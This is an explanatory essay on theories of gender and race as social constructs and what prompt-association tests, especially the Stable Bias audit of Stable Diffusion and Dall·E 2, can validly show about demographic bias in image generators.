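# Gender and ethnicity as social constructs, and what prompt-association tests can show about bias in generative models

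## Social categories and the tests that try to measure them

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, pictures, sound or video from a written instruction, called a prompt. Such models learn from large collections of human writing and images, and they reproduce many of the patterns in that material, including patterns in who does which job. Researchers look for these patterns with prompt-association tests. They ask a model for "a photo of a doctor" or "a story about a nurse" many times, note the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people in the results, and compare each group's share with some standard.

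People in a news photograph could be asked about their identity, ancestry or job, but a figure in a generated picture exists only in the picture. A researcher who labels that figure "woman" or "Black" is therefore recording perceived gender or perceived ethnicity, the category that viewers assign from appearance, name, voice or setting. How much of gender and ethnicity this captures depends on what gender and ethnicity are. Philosophers and sociologists have given several incompatible answers, most of which start from the idea that both are social constructs.

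### What it means to call a category a social construct

A social construct is a category whose membership conditions and consequences come from social practice. Citizenship is an uncontroversial example. No medical examination can reveal it, and legislators could have written its conditions differently. People still regard it as real, and it determines where a person may live and work.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, make the same point about race. Historical events, political power and colonial conquest created or shaped racial categories, and all of these could have gone differently. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes had earlier proposed that fairness researchers replace official racial categories with groups that software infers from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that this avoids the problem,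 because race is a way people sort one another, with material effects, and a measure that replaces race with something tidier no longer captures that sorting.

Mallon (2004), in *Passing, Traveling and Reality*, distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "social construction". The weak sense is only that race is not a robust biological kind, while the strong sense is that race is real, but in a non-biological way. The strong sense is the one that matters for audits, since there would be little point in measuring the treatment of groups that did not exist.

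Old racial schemes are good evidence that racial lines could be drawn differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, François Bernier produced the first important one in 1684. He put most Europeans in a single race with North Africans, Persians and the people of northern and central India, and gave the inhabitants of Lapland a race of their own. Modern genetics has not settled the boundaries, because although genetic variation is real, researchers choose how many groups to look for. If they program their software to find four clusters in human genetic data, they get European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, but if they set it to find two, they get only the African and Amerindian ones.

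Some philosophers reject constructivism about race. Naomi Zack, and Anthony Appiah in earlier work, held that the word "race" refers to nothing because biological races do not exist. Quayshawn Spencer defends the opposite view, that the categories of the US government's Office of Management and Budget match five populations that geneticists have identified. Joshua Glasgow thinks that races are neither biological nor social, and that the word means large groups that differ in visible traits such as skin color. Glasgow's view is a minority one, but it matters for audits because, if it is right, a picture can show nearly everything there is to race, whereas on constructivist accounts it shows much less.

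### Accounts of gender, and what a picture could show of each

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) lists four ways theorists have characterized gender: as an everyday accomplishment, a performance, a social position and a subjective identity. All four treat gender as social, but they locate it in different places.

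*Doing Gender* (West and Zimmerman, 1987) examines ordinary encounters and distinguishes sex, sex category and gender, which everyday speech treats as one thing. Sex is a classification by biological criteria that a society has agreed on. Sex category is the classification people give one another in daily life, where those criteria are rarely visible. Gender is the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what others expect of someone in that sex category.

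West and Zimmerman, following the sociologist Harvey Sacks, argue that people assign sex categories by an "if-can" test. If someone can pass for a member of a category, people treat them as a member unless something speaks against it. They retell the case of a child who looked at a picture of someone in a suit and tie and said it was a man because he had a penis. The child had inferred the anatomy from the clothes, and labellers in an audit make nearly the same kind of inference. West and Zimmerman also quote an acquaintance who could not categorize a salesperson in a computer store, even after considering facial hair, chest, shoulders, hands, voice and manner. A generated picture offers some of those cues, but it has no voice and does not interact with the viewer.

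So a picture can show enough for a viewer to assign a sex category, but not necessarily enough to show gender in West and Zimmerman's sense. One of their examples is a young woman engineer who designed an airplane. Custom required the designer to join the first flight and then give a stag dinner for the workmen. Her colleagues urged her not to fly, but she flew, gave the dinner, paid for it, and left after the first round of toasts. A photograph of her at a drawing board would count as one woman engineer and show none of these events. A generated story could include them, but a researcher who only counted its pronouns would still miss them.

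Butler (1988) goes further, arguing in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* that no gendered self exists behind the acts that seem to express it. On this account, gender is an identity formed over time through "a stylized repetition of acts". Convention shapes these gestures and movements, and other people punish those who get them wrong. The repetition makes gender look natural, but repeating the acts differently could change it. A single image shows only one moment, so it cannot show repetition. The closest equivalent in a generative model is a pattern across its output, such as a thousand images of engineers with the same hard hat and stubble. However, this comparison extends Butler's theory beyond people, and nothing in an image corresponds to the pressure that keeps people performing gender.

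Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, asks a different kind of question: which concept of gender would be most useful to people who want to end injustice? The answer in Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, is a social position. On this definition someone is a woman if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Other people regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
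2. In the dominant ideology of her society, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate.
3. Her meeting the first two conditions plays a part in her systematic subordination.

Haslanger defines a man in the parallel way, with privilege in place of subordination. She accepts the surprising results that a female whom nobody subordinates on these grounds is not a woman in this sense, and that feminism should aim for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females.

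Only the first condition concerns how someone looks. A generated image of an engineer meets something like it when a viewer takes the engineer for a woman. The second condition is a fact about the viewer's society, and the third is a fact about a person's life, which a generated figure does not have. A story can at least depict the third, for instance by describing an engineer who earns less than her colleagues.

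Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition leaves out many trans women. If the people around a trans woman see her as a man, or as a man pretending, she fails the first condition. She can fail it even when everyone respects her as a woman, if their respect does not rest on beliefs about her body. Jenkins keeps Haslanger's social position under the name "gender as class" and gives equal standing to "gender as identity". A person has a female gender identity when her internal "map" works to guide someone classed as a woman through the social and material realities typical of women in that context.

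A person with this map need not conform to the norms. One woman may find hair on her own legs unacceptable, while another leaves hers alone and knows that she is breaking a norm. For Jenkins, what matters is that both take the norm to apply to them. But a person whose whole idea of femininity was wearing green socks would not have a female gender identity, because no society attaches that norm to women.

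No picture shows an internal map. A text can come closer, since a character can declare herself a woman, and within the fiction that may settle the matter. Kirk-Giannini has since proposed combining the two approaches, so that identity determines a person's gender where the person has one and social position determines it otherwise. Neither part of this rule gives a generated engineer a gender. That seems right whichever theory one prefers, because the count concerns viewers' reactions, which are part of how gender works among people.

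### Race and ethnicity: ascribed, claimed, inherited, visible

Ethnicity is membership of a group that people define by supposed common descent, culture or origin. Many audits use the word interchangeably with race, but theorists distinguish the two in different ways. The sociologists Stephen Cornell and Douglas Hartmann tie race to perceived physical traits and to categories that outsiders typically impose, and ethnicity to a sense of shared ancestry, language or religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses their distinction. Haslanger tentatively suggests that an ethnic group becomes a racialized group when its supposed origins determine its place in a social hierarchy. On this view, Irish and Italian Americans could once be races in the United States but are not now.

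People have more choice about their ethnicity than about their race. Someone who looks white and has Irish ancestors can choose whether to identify as Irish but has little choice about being white. An image can make someone recognizably Irish only by adding a shamrock or a similar symbol, so a test that looks for visible ethnicity rewards models for adding such symbols.

Even the single word "race" refers to several things. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth lists six and argues that researchers who use "race" for all of them are comparing distinct though correlated variables. The following table compares these six with what a generated output could show.

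| Dimension | What settles it | In a generated picture | In a generated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person's own sense of belonging | Absent | Present if a character states it |
| Self-classification | The box the person ticks | Absent | Present if the plot includes it |
| Observed race | The judgement of other people | Present once viewers judge | Suggested by names, speech and description |
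| Reflected race | What the person believes others see | Absent | Present if a character thinks about it |
| Phenotype | Skin, hair, facial features | Present, subject to lighting and style | Present as far as the text describes it |
| Ancestry | Descent | Absent | Present if someone tells it |

One person can fall into different categories on different dimensions. IAPHS's *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, an article from an association of population health researchers, quotes Roth's example of Salvador, a man from Puerto Rico. Salvador believes that Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. He checks White on the census because no listed option fits, and in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him think of himself as closer to White than to Black. A portrait of Salvador would not convey the accent or name that he believes lead Americans to see him as Hispanic.

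Researchers do not always know which dimension of race their data records. The most famous dataset in algorithmic fairness comes from the debate over whether the COMPAS software rated Black defendants in Florida as riskier than white ones, and it lists a race for every defendant. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists behind the analysis how the county had assigned these labels, and he did not know. Police records elsewhere may rely on self-identification, state documents or an officer's observation, and a person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction. An audit of generated pictures is better off in one respect, because its labels can only record observed race or phenotype, but problems arise when people treat those labels as measuring anything more.

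### The parts of a prompt-association test

In an early audit, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, two models that produce pictures from written descriptions. Both models date from 2022, so the results are out of date, but later tests have largely kept the design.

The test begins with a prompt template, such as "a photo of a ___", which the researcher fills in from a list. Naik used occupations, personality traits and the word "person". A neutral prompt names the occupation but no gender or ethnicity, so the model's defaults determine both. People have such defaults too. West and Zimmerman note that speakers say "female doctor" and "male nurse" because "doctor" and "nurse" already imply a gender. Naik also ran expanded prompts, such as "a male housekeeper", to see whether a more specific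 request removes the skew.

The next step is to sample the same prompt repeatedly. An image model starts from random noise, so the same prompt yields a new picture each time, and one picture gives almost no information about the model's tendency. A single picture of a male engineer is not biased, because skew is a property of the whole set of pictures.

In the labelling step, people or software decide which group each figure appears to belong to. Naik used both paid online workers and software, with two genders and seven races from a published list. Naik described the labels as perceived attributes because the figures were not real people. Critics object to letting software assign gender at all, and the choice of ethnic categories can change the result.

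The researcher then needs a reference distribution, the group shares to compare the output with. Naik used workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and an earlier study's results from Google image search. Other options are equal shares for each group and the shares in the model's training data. The comparison produces a score. The share of women was within five percentage points of the labor statistics in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. The word "person" produced 70 percent men in DALL-E 2 and 66 percent women in Stable Diffusion. A score therefore describes only one version of one model, not AI in general.

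### One hundred engineers

Suppose that a researcher asks a model for "an engineer" 100 times, and labellers judge that 20 of the images show women. The observed share is p = 0.20. Another hundred images would give a slightly different number, and the standard error estimates how much such numbers vary:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.04

The usual 95 percent interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 0.20 ± 0.078, or roughly 12 to 28 percent. The Wilson interval, a somewhat better formula for small samples, gives 13 to 29. If the researcher repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the long-run share, meaning the share that this model would produce for this prompt, at these settings, with these labellers. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images. A tolerance of five points, like the one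 in Naik's score, is strict, because at 100 images per occupation, some occupations whose long-run share exactly matched the labor statistics would miss it by chance.

The interval covers only this kind of error. Suppose the labellers filed a fifth of the figures whom most viewers would take for women under "men", and made no other mistakes. Then 20 labelled women correspond to 25 perceived women. With 10,000 images, the researcher would get a share near 20 percent and an interval of less than one point on either side, although the perceived share is near 25 percent. The interval also doesn't cover the effect of the prompt's wording. "An engineer at her desk" would obviously change the result, but "a software engineer", "a railway engineer" and "a portrait of an engineer" may also give different results, and a hundred images from one wording provide no information about that. If the claim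 is about engineers in general, ten images from each of ten wordings would be better than a hundred from one.

The 20 percent figure can support different but compatible conclusions, depending on the reference distribution. Compared with equal shares, women are clearly underrepresented, because 50 percent lies far outside the interval. If women held 16 percent of engineering jobs in the country in question, the test would show no clear departure from the workforce. If they made up 35 percent of the engineers in the training images, the same count would suggest bias amplification, meaning that the output is more imbalanced than the data.

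The count supports a modest but useful conclusion, that under these conditions viewers like these labellers would see a woman in between an eighth and three tenths of the pictures. It does not establish that 20 of the figures are women, since none of them has a gender identity or a social position. It also does not show what those figures are doing or whether anybody is worse off.

### Two kinds of harm

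In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues distinguished allocational harm from representational harm, and most of this literature has adopted the distinction. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, money or services unfairly, as when hiring software ranks women's applications lower. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning way or leaves it out. This counts as harm even if nobody loses a job, because the portrayal or omission itself injures the group's standing.

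A skewed set of pictures of engineers may be a representational harm. It leads to allocational harm only if someone uses the pictures, other people see them, and those people change what they do, and each of these steps needs its own evidence. An example in Jenkins suggests two places to look for it. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman reacts to how he perceives her, so this discrimination reaches everyone he classes as a woman, whatever their identity. A woman who never applies for the better-paid job because she has absorbed a low view of women's abilities acts on how she perceives herself. Pictures of engineers might influence the employer's expectations or the applicant's. Perceived gender is the right thing to count when studying the effect on employers, but only a stand-in when studying the effect on applicants.

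The first route also explains why a crude label can be useful. Dong and Wang mention women and nonbinary researchers who feel out of place when they walk into a room at a computer science conference full of people who appear to be men. They feel this way without knowing how the others identify.

### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the claims people make from it. The same score, such as 20 percent, can therefore be valid evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

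In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a widely used scheme for measuring concepts. Researchers start from a background concept, the range of meanings attached to a word like "democracy" or "bias". They narrow it to a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition, then choose indicators for it and obtain scores. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied similar thinking to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). In 2025, Wallach and a larger group applied Adcock and Collier's levels to generative AI and criticized evaluators for tending to go straight from the background concept to the test. This is easy to do with prompt-association tests, since an evaluator can start with "gender bias" and write fifty prompts without ever stating which bias they are supposed to detect.

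Content validity is the extent to which an indicator matches the definition of a concept, covering its important parts and leaving out what does not belong. If the concept is "how often viewers will see a woman when someone asks for an engineer", counting perceived women covers it well. If it is "unfair portrayal of women", the count misses posture, dress, rank and everything else about the portrayal. If the concept includes the treatment of nonbinary people, a test with only two labels cannot measure that part of it.

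A test has convergent validity when its scores agree with those of other measures of the same concept. To check this, a researcher might use a second group of labellers, reword the prompts, or ask for full scenes instead of portraits. Agreement is weaker evidence if the measures share a flaw. For example, two face classifiers trained on the same photographs may agree perfectly while both misclassify the same faces.

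Consequential validity, which Jacobs and Wallach adopted from educational testing theory, concerns the effects of using a measure. A developer who wants a better score can push every occupation towards equal shares, which may make the pictures better or worse for the people who see them. Routine labelling may also spread the idea that gender can be read from a face. Measurement theorists have argued for decades over whether such effects are a matter of validity or only of ethics. Dong and Wang separate the two, arguing that predicting someone's gender can be illegitimate because it overrides that person's authority over their own gender, even when the resulting numbers validly measure a disparity.

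### The ancestor: the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists had already had much of this argument about people. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, a keyboard sorting task. In a version about gender and work, participants press one key for men's names and words like "salary", and another for women's names and words like "kitchen". Then the pairing changes, so women's names share a key with "salary". Most people are faster in one arrangement than in the other, and the score is the difference in response time, adjusted for how variable the person's responses are. The test was attractive because participants didn't have to admit to a prejudice or even know they had one.

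Researchers have disputed the meaning of the score ever since. Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock argued in 2004 that a quick response may reveal familiarity with a stereotype, which a person can have without endorsing it. When the same people take the test twice, the correlation between their two results is around 0.5, which is low for a test used to judge individuals. Greenwald and colleagues reviewed studies on many topics in 2009 and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between scores and people's judgements and conduct. Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked at racial and ethnic discrimination in 2013 and found a correlation of around 0.15, which corresponds to some 2 percent of the variation. Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied that small effects add up when they touch millions of people or the same person many times. That may be so, but their argument supports using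 the test to measure populations and does little to support using it to judge individuals.

In 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test applied to computers the idea of inferring an attitude from the strength of an association. It replaces response times with distances between words in a language model's numerical representation. Prompt-association tests count outputs instead, such as pictures of engineers that a user might receive, so researchers no longer have to infer a hidden attitude from a delay of some milliseconds. It is still difficult to predict a model's behavior in ordinary use. People who want a picture of an engineer may also specify a bridge, a decade or a country, and a hundred answers to a prompt without those details are only indirect evidence about what they will get.

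## The Stable Bias audit: comparing images without labelling each person

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to audit image generators without labelling the people pictured, because invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity. *Stereotype-Free Classification of Fictitious Faces* (2020) had already made a similar point about an older kind of image software, whose faces had no ground truth for "woman" or "white". But a model can still draw some kinds of people far more often than others, and Luccioni and colleagues measured this by comparing pictures with other pictures. If a model's pictures of engineers resemble its pictures of "a man", that is evidence about its defaults, and finding it doesn't require labelling any of the engineers as men.

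Stable Bias tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and Dall·E 2. All three models date from 2022, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have reused the images and adapted the method.

### How the comparison works

The researchers first generated reference images with the prompt "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They included "at work" to make these images easier to compare with pictures of occupations, which usually show a workplace. The gender slot held "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". The ethnicity slot was either blank or held one of 16 phrases, such as "Black", "Latinx" and "First Nations". The researchers had started from the US census and added synonyms, so the list has both "White" and "Caucasian", and four phrases for the indigenous peoples of North America. The four gender options and 17 ethnicity options make 68 prompts,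 and each of the three models generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 2,040.

Luccioni and colleagues then generated the pictures to test. They took 146 occupation names from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and made 210 pictures of each occupation with each model, about 92,000 in total. Many of the prompts also contained one of 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" or "compassionate", according to the project's demonstration page on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and it employed three of the four researchers.

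To compare so many pictures, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. They used BLIP, a visual question-answering model, and asked it of each picture, "What word best describes this person's appearance?" For this step they ignored the answer and averaged the numbers BLIP used to represent the words of the question while processing the picture. Pictures that BLIP represents similarly therefore lie close together on the map, and the wording of the question makes the embedding depend more on the depicted figure than on the background.

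Next, they used Ward clustering to divide the 2,040 yardstick pictures into 24 groups, which they called regions. This procedure starts with each picture in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups, until 24 remain. It uses only the embeddings, not the words of the prompts. The researchers looked up which prompts had produced the pictures in each region only after the clustering was done.

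Finally, the researchers assigned each occupation picture to the region whose center best matched its embedding. If a picture of a laboratory technician falls in a region full of pictures for "White man", that shows only that it resembles what these models draw when prompted for a white man. It does not establish the technician's gender or ethnicity.

### What the occupation pictures resembled

One region contained 40.1 percent of the occupation pictures. Its reference pictures came mostly from prompts that left gender open or specified "man", and the most common ethnicity options in those prompts were "Caucasian", "White", no stated ethnicity and "Latinx". The next largest region contained 12.6 percent, and its reference pictures came mainly from prompts with "woman" and "White". The region where "woman" and "Black" were most common contained only 2.7 percent.

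To compare the models with the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of women among US workers and divided the ranking into fifths. For each fifth, they counted the pictures in every region where "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Occupations ranked by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Dall·E 2 |
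|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that landed in "woman" regions was close to women's share of the jobs in the fifths of occupations with the fewest and the most women, but lower in the fifths between. For Dall·E 2 it was lower in every fifth, most strikingly in the middle one, where women held 47 percent of the jobs but only 6 percent of the pictures landed in "woman" regions.

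For ethnicity, the researchers reranked the occupations by the share of Black workers, then added up the regions where "Black" was among the four most common ethnicity phrases.

| Occupations ranked by share of Black workers | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Dall·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Second | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
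| Fourth | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Highest fifth | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

The Stable Diffusion figures broadly rise with the share of Black workers, while those for Dall·E 2 hardly move.

Results for some occupations were more extreme than the averages. In a coarser version of the analysis, with 12 regions, nearly 98 percent of Dall·E 2's accountants fell in the region dominated by "man" and "White", though women hold 62 percent of accounting jobs in the labor statistics. All of its truck drivers and machinists fell in the same region. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95 percent of receptionists fell in a region where "woman" was the most common term.

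The adjectives in the prompts also affected the results. With "compassionate", 36 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures fell in regions led by "man", compared with 71 percent for "intellectual" and 73 percent for "unreasonable". For Dall·E 2, the figures were 76, 90 and 85 percent. The fifths therefore seem to average over many wordings. This makes them steadier than a result from one prompt, but they do not quite show how the models respond to a plain request for "a plumber".

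Luccioni and colleagues also tested nine or more popular models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion, and these differed a great deal. One, DreamShaper, generated more women than the workforce would suggest, with 61 percent of its pictures in "woman" regions in the middle fifth. But in the fifth with the most Black workers, only 3.7 percent of its pictures were in "Black" regions, a contrast that a single "diversity" score would have hidden.

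### The caption analysis

A separate analysis used words instead of regions. Captioning software described each picture, and nearly 98 percent of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman". Of those captions, 38.0 percent mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5 percent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0 percent for Dall·E 2, while women made up 47.0 percent of workers in the average occupation. BLIP's one-word answers about appearance gave similar shares, though fewer than half of them mentioned gender. The largest shortfall was for clerks, with the share of women in the captions 57 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

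Some of the gaps depend on how a word is matched to an official category. In the labor figures used in the audit, 83 percent of cleaners are men and 89 percent of maids are women. The captions mentioned women more often among cleaners than these figures would suggest, but this may only mean that "cleaner" covers different jobs in the generated images than in the official statistics.

The captions also provide a check on the region scores. Averaging the five rows of the first table gives "woman" shares of 38.6, 33.6 and 17.6 percent. These are within about a point of the caption figures for both versions of Stable Diffusion and about two points lower for Dall·E 2. This is good evidence that the region scores track the usual visual signs of gender. It is also slightly awkward for the project, because software that simply wrote "man" or "woman" gave almost the same overall result as the method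 designed to avoid those labels. The two methods were not wholly independent, however, since the captioner and BLIP had both learned from the MS-COCO photograph collection.

No equivalent check exists for ethnicity. The published caption analysis compares only gendered words, so the figures for "Black" rest on the regions alone.

### How varied the pictures were

The researchers also wanted a measure of variety that did not single out any group, and for this they used entropy. If pᵢ is the share of a model's pictures that falls in region i, the entropy is

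H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's pictures across the regions is zero when every picture falls in the same region. With 12 regions, the maximum is log₂ 12, or about 3.58, which a model reaches when its pictures are spread evenly.

For the occupation pictures, the scores were 2.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.86 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.36 for Dall·E 2. Raising 2 to the power of a score gives the number of regions that would produce the same variety if used equally, which is about five for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two and a half for Dall·E 2. For the yardstick pictures, all three models scored around 3.4, equivalent to ten or eleven regions. All three could therefore draw a wide range of people when prompted to, and the differences in their occupation scores came from what they drew when the prompt didn't specify gender or ethnicity.

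The April 2026 survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* lists this audit among the embedding analyses, and objects that such studies treat equal representation as fair without justifying that target well. The criticism applies better to the entropy score than to the comparison by fifths, which uses the workforce as its standard. An even spread over the 12 regions would be an odd goal, because one region contains stereotyped pictures of Native Americans and a model could raise its entropy by generating more of them.

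### Whether the labels come back

The method avoids labels as long as the regions have only numbers. The researchers could report, for example, that 40 percent of a model's pictures of workers fall in region 4 and show readers what those pictures look like. But to compare a model with the workforce, they had to decide which regions count as "woman", and every occupation picture was then either included in the "woman" total or left out of it. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) counts embedding distance as one way of classifying the people in generated images, alongside human annotators and trained classifiers. Dong and Wang think the clusters avoid some of the implications of direct classification, but they doubt that any method can avoid prediction completely.

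These labels are also rougher than ordinary ones. A region counted as "woman" if that phrase was among its top two out of four, so the count included a region where "non-binary" came first and "woman" second. A region counted as "Black" if that option was among its top four out of 17, so this count included a region where "Southeast Asian" came first, "Black" second and "Indigenous" third. That region contained 3.1 percent of the occupation pictures, more than either of the two large regions where "Black" came first. A large share of the pictures counted as "Black" in the second table may therefore be ones that most viewers would put in another group. The researchers looked at examples from several regions themselves and found that these fitted the descriptions, but they did not ask viewers to sort the pictures, so the size of the error is unknown.

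The regions have advantages over fixed labels. Since ethnicity and gender varied together in the prompts, a region can capture a combination of the two. In the 12-region version, the region made up largely of pictures for Black women received 3.9 percent of the occupation pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 4.7 percent from Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.1 percent from Dall·E 2. A test that counted women and Black people separately could miss how rarely Dall·E 2 showed Black women. Regions can also distinguish different appearances within a group. In the 48-region version, two regions had "Latinx" and "woman" as their leading phrases, but the people in them differed in skin tone and hair. An audit with a single "Latina" label would have treated the two regions as the same, or its classifier would have missed one of them.

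### A yardstick that the models drew themselves

A more serious problem is that the audit measures the models against regions made from their own images. The regions reflect how the models draw "a woman at work", which may be a narrow and stereotyped idea. A picture of a woman who does not fit that idea can end up in another region, where the audit will miss her.

Suppose a model generates 100 images of engineers, and most viewers would see 20 of them as women. Ten of the 20 have long hair and a blouse, like the model's images for "woman". The other ten have short hair and a hard hat, so the audit groups them with the images for "man" and reports that 10 percent of the engineers are women. If the developer changes the model so that all 20 have long hair and a blouse, the score doubles even though the number of women stays the same. Optimizing for this score could therefore make the portrayals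 worse.

There is evidence that models' default pictures of groups lean towards stereotypes. *ViSAGe* (2024) compared default pictures of 135 identity groups with pictures that included stereotyped or non-stereotyped attributes. For 121 of the groups, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones. The regions that the Stable Bias audit used to compare images provide an especially clear example. Hugging Face reports that in an earlier run with 24 regions, the fourth largest consisted entirely of people in large traditional headdresses, and nearly all of its prompts had used a term for Native Americans. A picture of a Native American accountant in an office shirt would be unlikely to be assigned to that region. Two other regions contained Native American figures in more ordinary professional settings, so the audit could have recognized some such accountants, but probably not all.

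The choice of embedding may have made this worse. Luccioni and colleagues preferred BLIP to CLIP, a widely used system for matching pictures with text, partly because regions built with BLIP separated the identity words better. This is a sensible way to test whether the embedding contains information about identity, but the features that best separate the words may be the most stereotyped ones, such as headdresses.

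The yardstick is also harder to interpret because it pools pictures from three models, each with its own visual style. Only 13 percent of the yardstick pictures in the Black women's region came from Dall·E 2, compared with the third expected if each model had contributed equally. With 48 regions instead of 12, a separate region of mostly Black women and non-binary people appeared, and 86.5 percent of its pictures came from Dall·E 2. Dall·E 2's pictures of Black women therefore seem to have differed from those of the other two models. This difference in style might explain part of Dall·E 2's score of 0.1 percent, but probably not the whole gap, because its figures were very low across all the "Black" regions.

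How much the circularity matters depends on the claim. The models' own pictures are the right comparison for the claim that Dall·E 2's accountants look like what it and the other models draw for "a white man". But the claim that viewers would see few women among those accountants has to be tested with viewers, or at least with a measure that does not come from the same models. The captions provide such a measure for gender, and their agreement with the regions suggests that few women overall were missed because they lacked long hair. The captions do not provide one for ethnicity, so the circularity is still a problem there.

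### Why "person" fell near "man" and "White"

The yardstick prompts included "person" and a blank ethnicity, so the researchers could see what the models drew when a prompt didn't specify gender, ethnicity or both. In the 12-region version, 56 percent of the pictures in the largest region came from "man" prompts, 42 percent from "person" prompts and none from "woman" prompts. Prompts with a blank ethnicity produced 29 percent of the region's pictures, although only one prompt in 17 left ethnicity blank. "White" and "Caucasian" prompts together produced another 57 percent. Pictures for "person" were also more common among Black men than Black women, making up 43 percent of the region dominated by Black men and 19 percent of the one dominated by Black women.

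Hugging Face describes this as markedness, the linguistic term for adding a word only when something differs from what people take to be normal, as in "female doctor". Users of these models had to specify less to get images of white men than of anyone else. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes an earlier comparison that also used "a front-facing photo of a person", in which most of the generated people had light skin.

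Some of the tendency exists before the model generates an image. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions in three releases of Stable Diffusion. The neutral images were consistently closer to the masculine ones. The same was true of the prompts' numerical representations, which a separate text component produces, even though the releases did not all use the same component. The way people write captions is a plausible deeper cause. If they mention gender or race mainly when it differs from what they expect, a model trained on their captions will associate the word "person" with the gender and race they do expect.

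The default is less stable than these results suggest. Naik and Nushi had found that the word "person" produced mostly women in the first version of Stable Diffusion. Luccioni and colleagues asked for a portrait of a person "at work" and pooled three models, and either choice could explain the difference. The mention of work may have led the models to produce men. Showing that image generators produce men by default when asked for a "person" would require testing prompts that don't mention work.

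### What happened to the non-binary prompts

A quarter of the yardstick prompts asked for a non-binary person. Most audits use only two genders, so this goes further, but the results are hard to interpret. In the 12-region version, 90 percent of the pictures in one region came from the "non-binary" prompts and the other 10 percent from "woman". In other regions, pictures for "non-binary" often appeared with those for "woman" and less often with those for "man".

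The models seem to have depicted non-binary people as a particular type. In the earlier run described by Hugging Face, the people in one mostly non-binary region all had similar glasses and haircuts, which are poor guides to gender. Between 4 and 6 percent of the occupation pictures fell in the comparable region of the 12-region version, with the highest share for Dall·E 2. A picture of an accountant could have fallen there because of the glasses alone, so the higher share doesn't show that Dall·E 2 represented non-binary people best.

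The comparison with the workforce leaves out the non-binary category because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for only two genders. The pictures for "non-binary" in mixed regions ended up in the "woman" total. None of the captions used the word "non-binary", but this is weak evidence about the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of a collection of 400 million captioned web images, notes that a recent labelling model rarely chose "non-binary" for real photographs either. Human annotators of another dataset chose it for fewer than 1 percent of people. Non-binary people have no common appearance, so a measure that relies on appearance can find only those who match a stereotype, and it would give a score near zero to a model that drew non-binary people as varied individuals.

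### Stated limits and interactive tools

Luccioni and colleagues acknowledged that BLIP and the captioning software had biases they could not control for, and tried to compensate by using several systems. They also could not inspect Dall·E 2, which was available only through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI had announced an adjustment to make the people in its images more diverse, but the researchers could not tell whether this had altered their prompts, or even whether they were testing the same model from one day to the next. Their identity terms suited North America and left out words relevant to many trans people. They added that none of them had a primary academic background in the social science of gender and ethnicity, and that they had no first-hand experience of many of the identities involved.

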